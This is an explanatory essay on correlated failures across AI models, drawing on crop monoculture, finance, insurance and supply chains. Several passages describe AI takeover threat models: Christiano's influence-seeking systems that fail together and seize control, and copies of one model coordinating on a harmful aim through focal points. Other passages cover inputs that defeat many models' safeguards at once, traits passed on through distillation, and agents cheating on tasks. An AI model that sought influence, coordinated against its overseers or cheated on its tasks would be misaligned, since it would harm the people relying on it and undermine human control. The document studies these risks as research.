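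Averages can also hide how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and some of those problems may have had faulty answer keys.

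Multiple-choice tests understate how often every model fails the same question, because when dozens of models guess, at least one will probably be right. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models tested failed the same 12.7% of them. However, AI models graded the written answers and may have made shared mistakes of their own.

Errors were slightly less alike between models from different developers. In Chen's comparison of 15 models, the average correlation between errors on a mixture of easier tests was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

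Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger drop in correlation may achieve little. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim, which a check based on disagreement would never catch. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

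p² + ρp(1−p)

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The chance that both accept a given false claim is then 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that chance to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

The researchers used simple detectors to read from the internal activity of 15 open models whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both models accepted 0.5% of false claims in some pairs and 29% in others, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the models came from different families.

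Not all leading models make similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from what was wanted. Among eight models developed by different organisations, the deviations had an average correlation of 0.90. The deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with those of the other eight. This is a clear exception to the rule that better models err more alike. However, random variation can hide a pattern when deviations are small, so the low correlations may partly reflect how well the two models did.

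### Similar models in a market

Ross and colleagues tested whether AI traders also deviate from good decisions in similar ways. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

Good traders should all buy when a share is priced below its value, so agreement on that would not be a sign of shared error. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, subtracted that response from its trades, and compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

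The leftovers were more alike for more capable models. Capability and a shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the differences between pairs of models, depending on how capability was measured, with nearly all of this coming from capability. Having the same provider made no clear difference.

Averaging over any number of these models could not reduce the variance of the leftovers below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Because the leftovers are correlated, averaging many models reduces the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones would.

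The sample had only seven models. They make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could affect much of the result. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would make their shared tendencies harder to detect, and the sample included the tiny Llama 3.2 3B. The most capable model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so none was among the leading models of late 2026.

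The researchers next simulated a market over 100 rounds, in which the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, so similarity between models is useful when they respond correctly to accurate information. With only AI traders, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The model that responded most strongly to a wrong price did best.

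This benefit disappeared when every trader received the same false commentary, and the damage grew with the share of AI traders. The commentary also included instructions to trade on the false value, so the failure came partly from following them.

Each simulated market used only one family of models, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have been more stable. A mixture might not have helped much, since the same false report can mislead different models. The simulated traders also began with the same holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. That would have made them act alike even with quite different models.

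### How few inputs can defeat many models

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an attacker looks for errors on purpose and gains most from an input that works on many models. For example, such an input might make a chatbot give dangerous advice it should refuse to give.

Ordinary security tests measure how easily each model can be defeated, but not whether the same input defeats them all. Suppose an attacker can defeat each of eight models. If one input works on all of them, finding it endangers every user. If each model needs a different input, the attacker has to find eight, and the developers may repair some models in the meantime.

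*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this difference. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of inputs that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. For the eight models, it is 1/8 if one input defeats them all and 1 if each needs its own. The smallest number is too hard to compute exactly for large models, so the researchers estimate it with a search that can overstate it.

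They measured two groups of open models before and after distillation, first from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The eight-model group came from five developers, while the six-model group consisted of five Qwen models and one Llama model. The table shows the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model in a group:

| Group | Original models | After the first teacher | After both teachers |
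|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

The first teacher had a larger effect on the eight-model group and the second had a larger effect on the six-model group, so neither was clearly more harmful. Defeating half of the eight models took an average of 2.0 inputs at first and 1.4 after both rounds.

A group of models can become easier to defeat together without each becoming much easier to defeat separately. In a group of ten small models, distillation reduced systemic robustness by 15.0% but average individual robustness by only 5.3%. The contrast was sharper among 20 simple programs of varied design that recognise handwritten digits. After all 20 had learned from one teacher, it took fewer inputs to defeat most of them, but their individual robustness hardly changed, so a security test of each program alone would have missed the new danger.

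The study compared distilled models with the originals but not with models distilled from different teachers. Extra training of any kind might weaken a model's safeguards, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from sharing a teacher. The digit experiment makes a shared teacher a more plausible cause, because each model's own robustness barely changed there.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

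A student model can inherit its teacher's faults even if developers remove harmful or mistaken outputs from the teacher's data before training. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out anything else. They then trained a copy of the original model on these numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. Harmful tendencies could pass to a student in the same way.

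This happens because the teacher and student models start with the same weights. The researchers proved that, in this case, a small step of training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher overall, or at least not away from it, even if those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

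Subliminal learning is therefore more likely to spread faults among models built from the same original than among models that different developers train from scratch. It probably does not explain why models from different developers give the same wrong answers in the comparisons above. But many companies build products on the same few downloadable models. If a company trains its model on the outputs of another model built from the same original, its model could pick up a fault that no inspection of the training data would reveal.

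### Which errors are shared

The evidence that models share errors is strongest for mistakes in facts, reasoning and estimates. Models from different developers make these mistakes together far more often than they would by chance, and the overlap usually grows as the models improve. Even models that differ can share errors when they all receive the same false information.

Some kinds of misbehaviour vary much more between models. For example, the security company Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker shows wide differences in how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Developers can apparently do a lot to change this behaviour, whatever their models have in common.

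Different rates also limit how closely the failures can match. If one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%, they can both cheat in at most 1% of paired runs, and the correlation between their failures cannot exceed about 0.08. But similar rates would not show that failures are independent, because two models that both cheat rarely might do so in the same scenarios.

Susceptibility to attack falls somewhere in between. The eight original models needed more than five inputs on average, so most of their weaknesses were not shared by the whole group, but models that learn from the same teacher may share more of them. Faults in one company's updates or servers, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, need not affect its rivals. A second supplier therefore helps most with such faults and least with false beliefs that both models learned from the same web pages.

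## Whether a shared AI fault could cause a catastrophe

Shared faults in AI systems have so far caused outages, bad answers and expense. For one to cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of essential services, five conditions would have to hold at the same time:

1. Essential sectors rely on the same model, or on models with the same weakness.
2. One trigger reaches them together.
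3. The resulting errors add up, instead of staying small and separate.
4. People cannot take over the work.
5. Repair comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

The Irish famine met all five conditions. The poor lived on potatoes that shared a weakness, the blight covered the island within weeks, every lost field made food scarcer, the hungry could not afford anything else, and nobody had resistant potatoes ready to plant. The CrowdStrike failure met the first two, but technicians could restore most machines by hand within days.

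Each condition needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that showing how a failure could start does not show that it would spread, or that recovery would fail. They also distinguish recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A fault that met all five conditions would be a disaster, but showing that it would lead to any of these outcomes would take further argument.

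However, the first condition helps to bring about the fourth, because the more an organisation relies on a model, the fewer people it tends to keep who could do the work without it.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he described a "correlated automation failure". In his account, developers make AI systems by trying many variations and keeping those that perform best. Some variations might happen to seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence, so selecting for good behaviour would not remove it.

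These systems would stay useful as long as that was their best way to gain influence. People would hand over more and more work to them. There would be occasional failures, such as an automated company that runs off with the money, but preventing them all might be expensive. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. An influence-seeking system would then have more to gain from controlling what came after a breakdown than from cooperating.

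Christiano expected the breakdown to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, worsening the disruption and pushing other systems into situations unlike their training, where they would fail too. Frightened people would also make mistakes.

In this account, the systems fail together because they face the same shock and the same change in incentives, even if different sectors use different models. A shared model would make joint failure easier, but buying from several developers would not rule it out. Christiano also said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. In the comments below the post, he wrote that he thought people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

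Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected there that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another. He wrote that the world might be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such coups likely, because the leaders can't coordinate. Wei Dai replied that strong coordination may be unnecessary, since many military commanders in China's warlord era seized power during the same period without a joint plan. Ngo thought the answer depended on how powerful each system was. He thought coordination against opposition would be difficult if the systems were about as powerful as companies, and fairly easy if they were as powerful as countries.

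Christiano later expanded on why people in a future economy might be unable to take back control, though he offered arguments rather than measurements of the present economy. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees to whom humanity has delegated its work. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from reversing the change. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that people who put an AI system to work today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may eventually do this part of the job too.

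### Why copies of one model might act together

Ngo's objection is weaker for copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 copies share a harmful aim that they can achieve only if at least 600 act at the same time. A copy that acts alone exposes the others. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of acting, the chance that at least 600 act is less than one in a billion. That chance rises to 50% if all the copies make the same decision.

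Copies of a model could reach the same decision without communicating because they run on the same weights. If one copy treats a public event, such as a war or a large power cut, as the signal to act, the others will probably do the same when they receive the news. Each copy can also predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place.

People solve similar problems by using options that stand out to everybody, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the clock. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Each model answered 28 multiple-choice questions 90 times each, with the options in varying orders. The questions came from an experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players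 succeed if they choose the same answer. The paper measured coordination as the chance that two randomly chosen players would match.

When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, several of which depended on culture. Models from one family matched substantially more often than a mixture of models did. Longer reasoning did not help. One model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't help players coordinate when their lists are in different orders.

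The models in these games were asked to cooperate and had no harmful aim, so the results concern ability, not intention. Copies in real use also work from different instructions and see different information, so one that drafts medical notes may never receive information about the power cut. Similarity also helps developers, because if copies behave alike, catching one misbehaving shows what the others would do.

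### How much depends on AI, and what could reach it

Researchers have much better data on how many organisations use AI than on how many could not operate without it. An average of 13% of EU companies outside finance reported using some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). They wrote it for the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. The figure is old for such a fast-moving technology, and it does not distinguish a company that drafts emails with AI from one that runs a refinery with it.

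Some of the uses are in essential industries. A specialist interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, described AI being used throughout the oil and gas business, from exploration to refineries and leak detection. But those may be many specialised programs rather than one general-purpose model, in which case a fault in one need not affect the others. Nobody has a complete list of uses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers and regulators struggle to track everything a widely used model supports, which also makes it hard to test the model for every use beforehand. The first condition therefore seems to hold for everyday office work, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for the core of several essential sectors at once.

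The second condition already holds. The Cloudflare failure, the US order of June 2026 and the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users each affected users around the world within days, though only the update changed ChatGPT's answers.

Attackers have a growing reason to look for such a trigger. Suppose breaking into a bank costs £1 million, while breaking into an AI provider that many banks share costs £50 million and gives access to all of them. Once more than 50 banks depend on the provider, attacking it is cheaper than attacking each bank. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves more generally that a rational attacker concentrates on the shared provider once enough firms depend on it. Past incidents are a poor guide to this danger, since most were ordinary crimes against less central targets. The numbers in the model are illustrative,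 so we can't use it to determine whether any real provider has passed the threshold.

### When errors add up in finance

An error in one sector often has little effect on another. A wrong dose in a hospital does not make a bank's credit scores less accurate. Financial firms, however, trade in the same markets and owe one another money. If one fund sells an asset because of its model's output, the price falls, and everyone else who holds that asset loses too.

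Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk in finance to five sources and ask how AI could aggravate each:

| Source of risk | How it causes trouble | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Banks lend for years but owe depositors money on demand | News of a flaw in a trusted model sets off a run |
| Common exposure | Many firms face the same risk | Firms with similar models take similar positions |
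| Interconnectedness | Losses pass from firm to firm | A few AI providers become hubs that link many firms |
| Lack of substitutes | A critical service has few suppliers | Firms cannot quickly replace a provider that fails |
| Leverage | Borrowed money magnifies booms and busts | Models react to bad news in the same way, which deepens the fall |

Cecchetti and colleagues then match these sources with eleven features of today's AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five sources. The small number of providers contributes to four, and so does the similarity of models. Unsettled law contributes to only one, because a court ruling could disable a provider that has few substitutes. They also list two features that AI might acquire in future: people could lose control of it, or could rely on it so completely that they can no longer do the tasks themselves. The second is the fourth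 condition above.

Their summary ranks the features by importance, measured by how many sources each contributes to rather than how much damage it could do. They acknowledge that a feature linked to two sources might be more dangerous than one linked to four. They also matched features to sources using their own judgement, not data from crises.

In a flash crash, such as the one in American share futures on 6 May 2010, automated trading drives prices down within minutes. So far, prices have usually recovered quickly, and only a few institutions have suffered. Cecchetti and colleagues think faster AI could spread such crashes beyond high-speed traders. They also note that finance had a monoculture before the current AI models, since four companies supply over half the market for risk-management software. They consider regulators' existing tools adequate, provided that regulators refine them.

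The third condition therefore holds in financial markets, at least in principle, and Ross and colleagues used simulated traders to show how false information can produce it. There is less evidence that errors would add up across sectors. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a plausible scenario in which a failure of AI that runs a power grid or telecom network stops digital payments and causes a financial crisis. That would be contagion between sectors, and a fault in a single system could cause it without any monoculture.

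### When many customers claim at once

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the chance that one event will bring claims from many customers. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim for an AI error, expects £10 million of claims a year. If the errors are independent, £20 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 670. If 600 of the customers use the same model, and it has an additional 1 in 200 chance each year of a fault that makes all 600 claim, average claims rise by only £3 million a year. But in a year with that fault, the insurer owes about £600 million more.

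*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies three sources of accumulated losses for insurers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The first is dependence on a handful of model providers. The second is an outside trigger that affects many separate agents, such as a method of defeating safeguards that works on every model. The third is interaction between agents, as when one bank's agent trades with another's. Hidden instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent could also spread a failure between companies that buy from different providers.

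Withdrawing a model can cause risk to accumulate even if the model has no fault, because thousands of businesses have to switch to another at the same time and their risks all shift together. Providers reduce the danger somewhat by offering several model families that fail in different ways, but this helps only if customers are spread across the families.

Insurers can also share a fault with each other. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads satellite or map data and gets a type of building wrong for every insurer that uses it. Another example is a language model that mistakes a threat to sue for a lawsuit already filed. Several insurers would then set aside too little or too much money at once, even if they had bought their software from different vendors. When the provider corrects the model, though, every insurer that installs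 the new version benefits.

### Where the comparison with crops fails

The clearest difference between a model and a crop is how quickly such a fault can be corrected. Resistant seed takes seasons to multiply, but a developer can restore the previous version of a model from a file, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in about a day. The fifth condition therefore usually does not hold for faults that somebody notices in models that run on the developer's own servers.

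Noticing a fault can take far longer. An Irish farmer could see and smell a rotten field, whereas Anthropic took a month to begin correcting the misrouted requests on its servers. If every version of a model has had the same error, there is no earlier version to go back to, and competitors' models may share the error too. The organisation using a system may also lack the knowledge needed to spot a fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers, and the firms that adapt their models, keep what they know about risks to themselves, often for commercial reasons, so the organisation that uses the system may never hear of those risks.

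Restoring a model doesn't undo what it has already done. If a bank's model decides 1,000 loan applications a day and goes wrong for 60 working days before anyone notices, the bank has 60,000 decisions to review. At 15 minutes each, the review takes 15,000 hours. A hundred loan officers could finish in about four weeks. If the bank has kept only five, they need about 80 weeks, and someone must also handle new applications.

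The bank can fall back on its loan officers, much as American seed companies could fall back on the normal maize lines they still had in 1970. But while the bank can store an old model on a disk, its staff will lose skills they no longer practise. This may happen even if they remain nominally in charge. Reed and colleagues warn that staff who approve an AI's suggestions may start doing so without exercising their own judgement. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew that advice came from an AI followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests.

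So far, people have coped with AI outages that lasted hours and a withdrawal that lasted weeks, mainly because they could still do the work themselves or use another model. The fourth condition does not generally hold today. It is harder to say how close any particular sector is to meeting it, because an organisation learns whether its staff can manage without AI only when they have to try. No known case has met all five conditions. This would most likely happen if a fault stayed hidden while organisations gave up their alternatives.

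### Do shared algorithms shut people out?

Some philosophers and computer scientists object to algorithmic monoculture on different grounds. They fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person whom one employer rejects will be rejected by all the others. Hedden and Raghavan examined this objection and several others, and found most of them weak.

Hedden and Raghavan mainly reply that if three people apply for two jobs, one will go without, whether or not the two firms share an algorithm. The second firm can still choose someone the first turned down. Critics often count applicants whom no human ever considers, such as the people without interviews in Kim and colleagues' count, but Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

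A subtler worry is that a shared hiring algorithm could shut out a whole group, such as an ethnic group. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, one biased algorithm could rank every member of a small group in the bottom ten, while 90 separate algorithms seem far less likely to all do so. But a candidate can miss out without being at the bottom of any firm's list. If 90 firms each have a different favourite, someone they all rank second still gets no job. Which arrangement is more likely to exclude a group depends on the assumptions made about the algorithms' biases.

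There are also arguments on both sides about whether sharing an algorithm gives people more power to improve their own prospects. With a single algorithm, applicants have only one system to learn to game, while a variety of algorithms rewards those who have the means to send more applications.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that, if everyone relies on one algorithm, a good option that gets poor early results may never be tried again. They prove that, over a long enough period, groups that learn independently are more likely to identify the better of two options. The advantage shrinks in practice because large online platforms deliberately try options that look second-best. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a single algorithm that pooled everyone's starting information also chose better people than separate algorithms did, and it learned roughly as much.

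None of this settles whether a shared fault could cause a catastrophe, because the argument about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs. When a hiring error denies one person a job, someone else gets it. In medicine, giving one patient the wrong dose does not free a correct one for somebody else, so if three patients take a medicine at a dose that a model recommended, anywhere from none to all three can be harmed. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit. They note that a shared ranking could exclude more people from film awards, since one actor can win them all, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

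### One powerful AI or many

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues for wide access to many competing models, partly because variety could reduce the danger from shared faults. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. In his view, wide access would let the people who defend computer systems use the same tools as attackers, and let developers use each other's AIs to check their own. He also thinks that measures to prevent misuse can lead towards totalitarianism. In an earlier essay, *Two AI futures to choose from*, he says the burden of proof is on those who favour a single trusted AI, because the fear of tyranny rests on a century of history and the fear of runaway AI largely on thought experiments.

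A reader commented below that essay that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine a world with a wide variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises the more general concern that defenders have to protect many weak points while an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists other concerns, including the constant risk that one of many powerful AIs attempts a takeover, but mainly argues that people have neglected the dangers of leaving everything to one organisation.

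The disagreement depends largely on whether a single dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of 20 developers has an independent 2% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does so is 33%, compared with 2% for a single developer. But the chance that all 20 do is practically zero, so there would almost certainly be safe systems to help contain a dangerous one. Having 20 developers is safer than having one if those systems can contain it, and more dangerous if they can't. Naam accepts roughly this test, as he says he would change his mind if he really believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

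If developers use similar methods and make similar mistakes, the chance of at least one dangerous system falls below 33%, but the chance that most of the systems are dangerous at once rises. The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of how varied their systems are. Having many developers also gives little protection to a hospital, a bank and an airline that have all chosen the same one.

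Others would rather have a few careful developers lead. The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a worldwide pause in AI development. If that fails, he wants the companies most concerned about safety to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, study how to make very advanced AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is in practice the same as racing for dominance, since in both cases a small group accelerates because it believes it is the good side. If that group's methods had a flaw it could not see, its lead would leave few independent systems able to find or compensate for the flaw.

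## Ways to limit the damage, and what they cost

Different safeguards interrupt a failure at different points. Growing or buying a wider variety reduces the number of users who share a weakness. Quarantine and staged release slow the spread. Stocks, seed banks and practice at working manually give users something to fall back on. A safeguard at the wrong point achieves little. Quarantine, for instance, would have done nothing about the contaminated valsartan.

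### Mixing varieties

Farmers in Yunnan, China, grow a glutinous rice that sells for a high price but is very susceptible to rice blast. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2000) describes a trial in which thousands of farmers planted rows of it between rows of resistant hybrid rice, on 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 in 1999. Blast was 94% less severe on the mixed glutinous rice than on the same rice grown alone, and the mixed glutinous rice yielded 89% more. By the end of the second year the farmers had stopped spraying against the disease. The susceptible plants stood farther apart than usual, and the resistant ones between them caught many of the spores.

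The mixture worked because the hybrid rice resisted the local strains of blast. Ireland's many potato varieties offered no such protection against late blight. Mixing also takes extra work. Yunnan's farmers harvested by hand and could pick the two kinds of rice separately, which a combine harvester can't do.

Users of software and AI need products that don't share the weakness they are guarding against. The encryption method HQC is a useful backup for ML-KEM because it relies on different mathematics. Combining many of the AI trading models that Ross and colleagues tested would help much less, because their shared errors made them equivalent to only about two independent models.

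### Slowing the spread

Two attempts to eradicate citrus canker, a bacterial disease that blemishes fruit and makes it drop early, had opposite results. After a 2004 outbreak around Emerald, the Australian state of Queensland destroyed about half a million orchard trees and banned replanting for a time. It declared the disease eradicated in 2009. Florida destroyed more than 16 million trees between 1995 and 2006, but the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 spread the bacteria so widely that the US government gave up.

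Staged release can similarly limit the damage from faulty software. In October 2018 Microsoft offered a major Windows update only to people who asked for it, a week before it planned to start sending it out automatically. The update deleted some of these users' documents. Microsoft withdrew it within days and released a corrected version in November. CrowdStrike's faulty file of 2024 did so much damage partly because the company had not released it in stages.

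Microsoft received reports of lost files from about 1 in 10,000 installations of the update. At that rate, a trial on 1,000 computers would have had only a 10% chance of including a case, and a trial on 30,000 a 95% chance. A trial also helps only if somebody notices the reports. Volunteers testing the update before its release had complained of missing files, but Microsoft overlooked their complaints among thousands of other comments.

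An attacker can defeat a staged release by delaying the attack. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' Orion, a program for managing networks, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the hackers, so it would have gone unnoticed in a trial lasting a few days.

Staging also delays urgent repairs. Suppose a company has a security fix for a million computers, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fix will crash all of them. Releasing it to everyone at once causes 1,000 crashes on average. A one-day trial on 1% of the computers would cut that average to 109 if it revealed nine in ten such faults. But if attackers break into 1 in 10,000 unprotected computers each day, the delay allows 99 break-ins. The trial is worthwhile unless a break-in is more than nine times as bad as a crash. If the attackers are ten times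 as active, the trial still prevents 891 crashes but allows 990 break-ins, and the company should probably skip it.

### Keeping something in reserve

Seed banks deliberately keep the kind of spare stock that helped American maize recover after 1970. The agricultural research centre ICARDA had a large collection of wheat, barley and other crops near Aleppo, and sent copies to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway before the Syrian war cut its staff off from the collection. In 2015 it withdrew about 38,000 samples, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and began returning fresh seed to the vault in 2017.

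That saved the collection, but it took two growing seasons to produce enough seed just for storage and research. A vault of dried seed also cannot protect Cavendish bananas, which have no seeds to store.

Stocks of finished goods help sooner, as long as somebody renews them. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the Canadian province of Ontario bought about 55 million N95 masks. It let most of them expire without replacing them, and had few left when Covid-19 arrived. A stock that hospitals regularly use and refill is less likely to expire, though it still costs money to store.

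Staff who know how to work without the usual system can also act as a reserve. When ransomware disabled computers across the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, workers at many plants switched to manual controls and printed orders. A week later, its extrusion business, which shapes aluminium into parts, was producing 70–80% of its normal output. The division that makes parts for buildings was still almost at a standstill because it depended more heavily on its computers.

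This reserve shrinks when people stop practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop. If the effect is real, a clinic that wants its doctors to cope with an AI outage should have them do some examinations without AI, and accept that they may miss growths the AI would have found.

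### When a second supplier is worth having

Suppose a buyer's only supplier fails 1% of the time. The buyer could instead split its order equally between that supplier and a second, independent one that fails 2% of the time.

| | One supplier | Order split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing nothing | 99% | 97.02% |
| Chance of losing half | 0% | 2.96% |
| Chance of losing everything | 1% | 0.02% |
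| Average capacity lost | 1% | 1.5% |

Splitting raises the average loss by half, because half the order comes from a worse supplier. It also triples the chance of some disruption, but makes a total loss 50 times less likely.

Let H be the harm from losing half the supply and T the harm from losing all of it. With one supplier, the average harm is 1% × T. With two, it is 2.96% × H + 0.02% × T. Splitting is better when 0.98% × T is greater than 2.96% × H, or when losing everything is more than about three times as bad as losing half. A shop that sells half as much when it has half the stock should stay with the better supplier. A hospital that can postpone operations when it loses half its IV fluids, but cannot treat septic shock without any, should probably split.

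The result changes if the suppliers are not independent. The next table keeps their failure rates the same but varies how often the second supplier is also down when the first fails.

| Share of the first supplier's failures that coincide with the second's | How many times worse a total loss must be than losing half |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 3 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 100% | Splitting never pays |

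So a moderate overlap leaves much of the benefit, but two brands that nearly always fail together are hardly worth paying for.

The calculation also leaves out the price of splitting the order between two factories, which was an extra £1 million a year in the earlier tablet example. If losing half the supply for a year would cost the buyer £5 million, splitting the order is worthwhile only if losing all of it would cost more than about £117 million.

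Giving the second supplier a tenth of the order is a compromise. The average loss rises only to 1.1%, and the second supplier keeps a working production line and its regulatory approval. But it would have to make ten times its usual amount to replace the first supplier, so the buyer also needs enough stock to last until it can.

A second supplier adds security risks. If a hospital sends patient records to two AI companies, and each has an independent 1% chance of a data breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is almost 2%. The hospital's staff also have to test, update and learn to use two products, and may do this less well than they would with one.

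### Testing whether suppliers are independent

A sensible first step is for a buyer to require each supplier to list the ingredient plants, AI models, cloud regions and network services it depends on, then look for names that appear on more than one list. Software developers already use a similar list of a program's components, called a "software bill of materials". Such a list would have helped the operators who spent a day of the PHP emergency working out whether they used PHP.

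However, suppliers can only list what they know. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point out that an AI developer does not know how customers will use its model. Some risks arise only when several companies' components interact, so no single company's list would include them.

A buyer can also switch off one supplier and see what else stops. Netflix, which runs its streaming service in Amazon's cloud, regularly practises moving all its traffic out of one of Amazon's regions. When Amazon's database service failed in Virginia in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption. A bank with two AI tools could block its connection to one model for an afternoon to see whether both tools depend on it.

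Such a test can still be falsely reassuring, because a backup supplier that can serve one hospital may not be able to serve them all. Only a joint exercise, in which many buyers lose the same supplier at once, would show whether the backup has enough capacity.

A buyer of AI models can measure their shared errors directly. Suppose a bank runs 2,000 past cases with known answers through two models, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about five cases. If both are wrong on 40, the correlation between their errors is about 0.37, and the second model repeats 40% of the first one's mistakes instead of 5%. The bank should use its own cases, since two models can differ on a public test and still make the same mistakes on the bank's work.

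Rare errors are much harder to test for. If two models each make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will fail on the same case only once in a million. A bank that checks 3,000 cases and finds no joint mistakes can be 95% confident only that the joint rate is below 1 in 1,000. That is about the error rate of a single model, so the test doesn't show that adding the second one helps. Buyers also have to repeat these tests in case a vendor has changed models.

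### Why buyers choose too little diversity

Even a buyer that knows the risks may have good reason not to diversify. Suppose 100 hospitals buy a medicine from one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing each year. If it fails, the hospitals compete for replacements, so the harm to each is £10,000 multiplied by the number of hospitals that have lost their supply. A failure therefore does £1 million of harm to each hospital, which averages out at £10,000 a year.

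An independent second supplier is just as reliable but costs a hospital £15,000 a year more. A hospital that switches reduces its own average harm by £9,900 a year, because it no longer competes with 99 others when its supplier fails. It also reduces the average harm to each of those 99 by £100 a year, another £9,900 in total. Switching therefore prevents £19,800 of harm a year for £15,000, but no hospital switches because the one that pays gets only half of the benefit.

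The hospitals' total cost would be lowest if 12 or 13 of them used the second supplier. After paying the higher price, they would save only £31,200 a year, or about 3% of the original harm. The extra diversity is worth having in this example, but a high enough price would outweigh the benefit.

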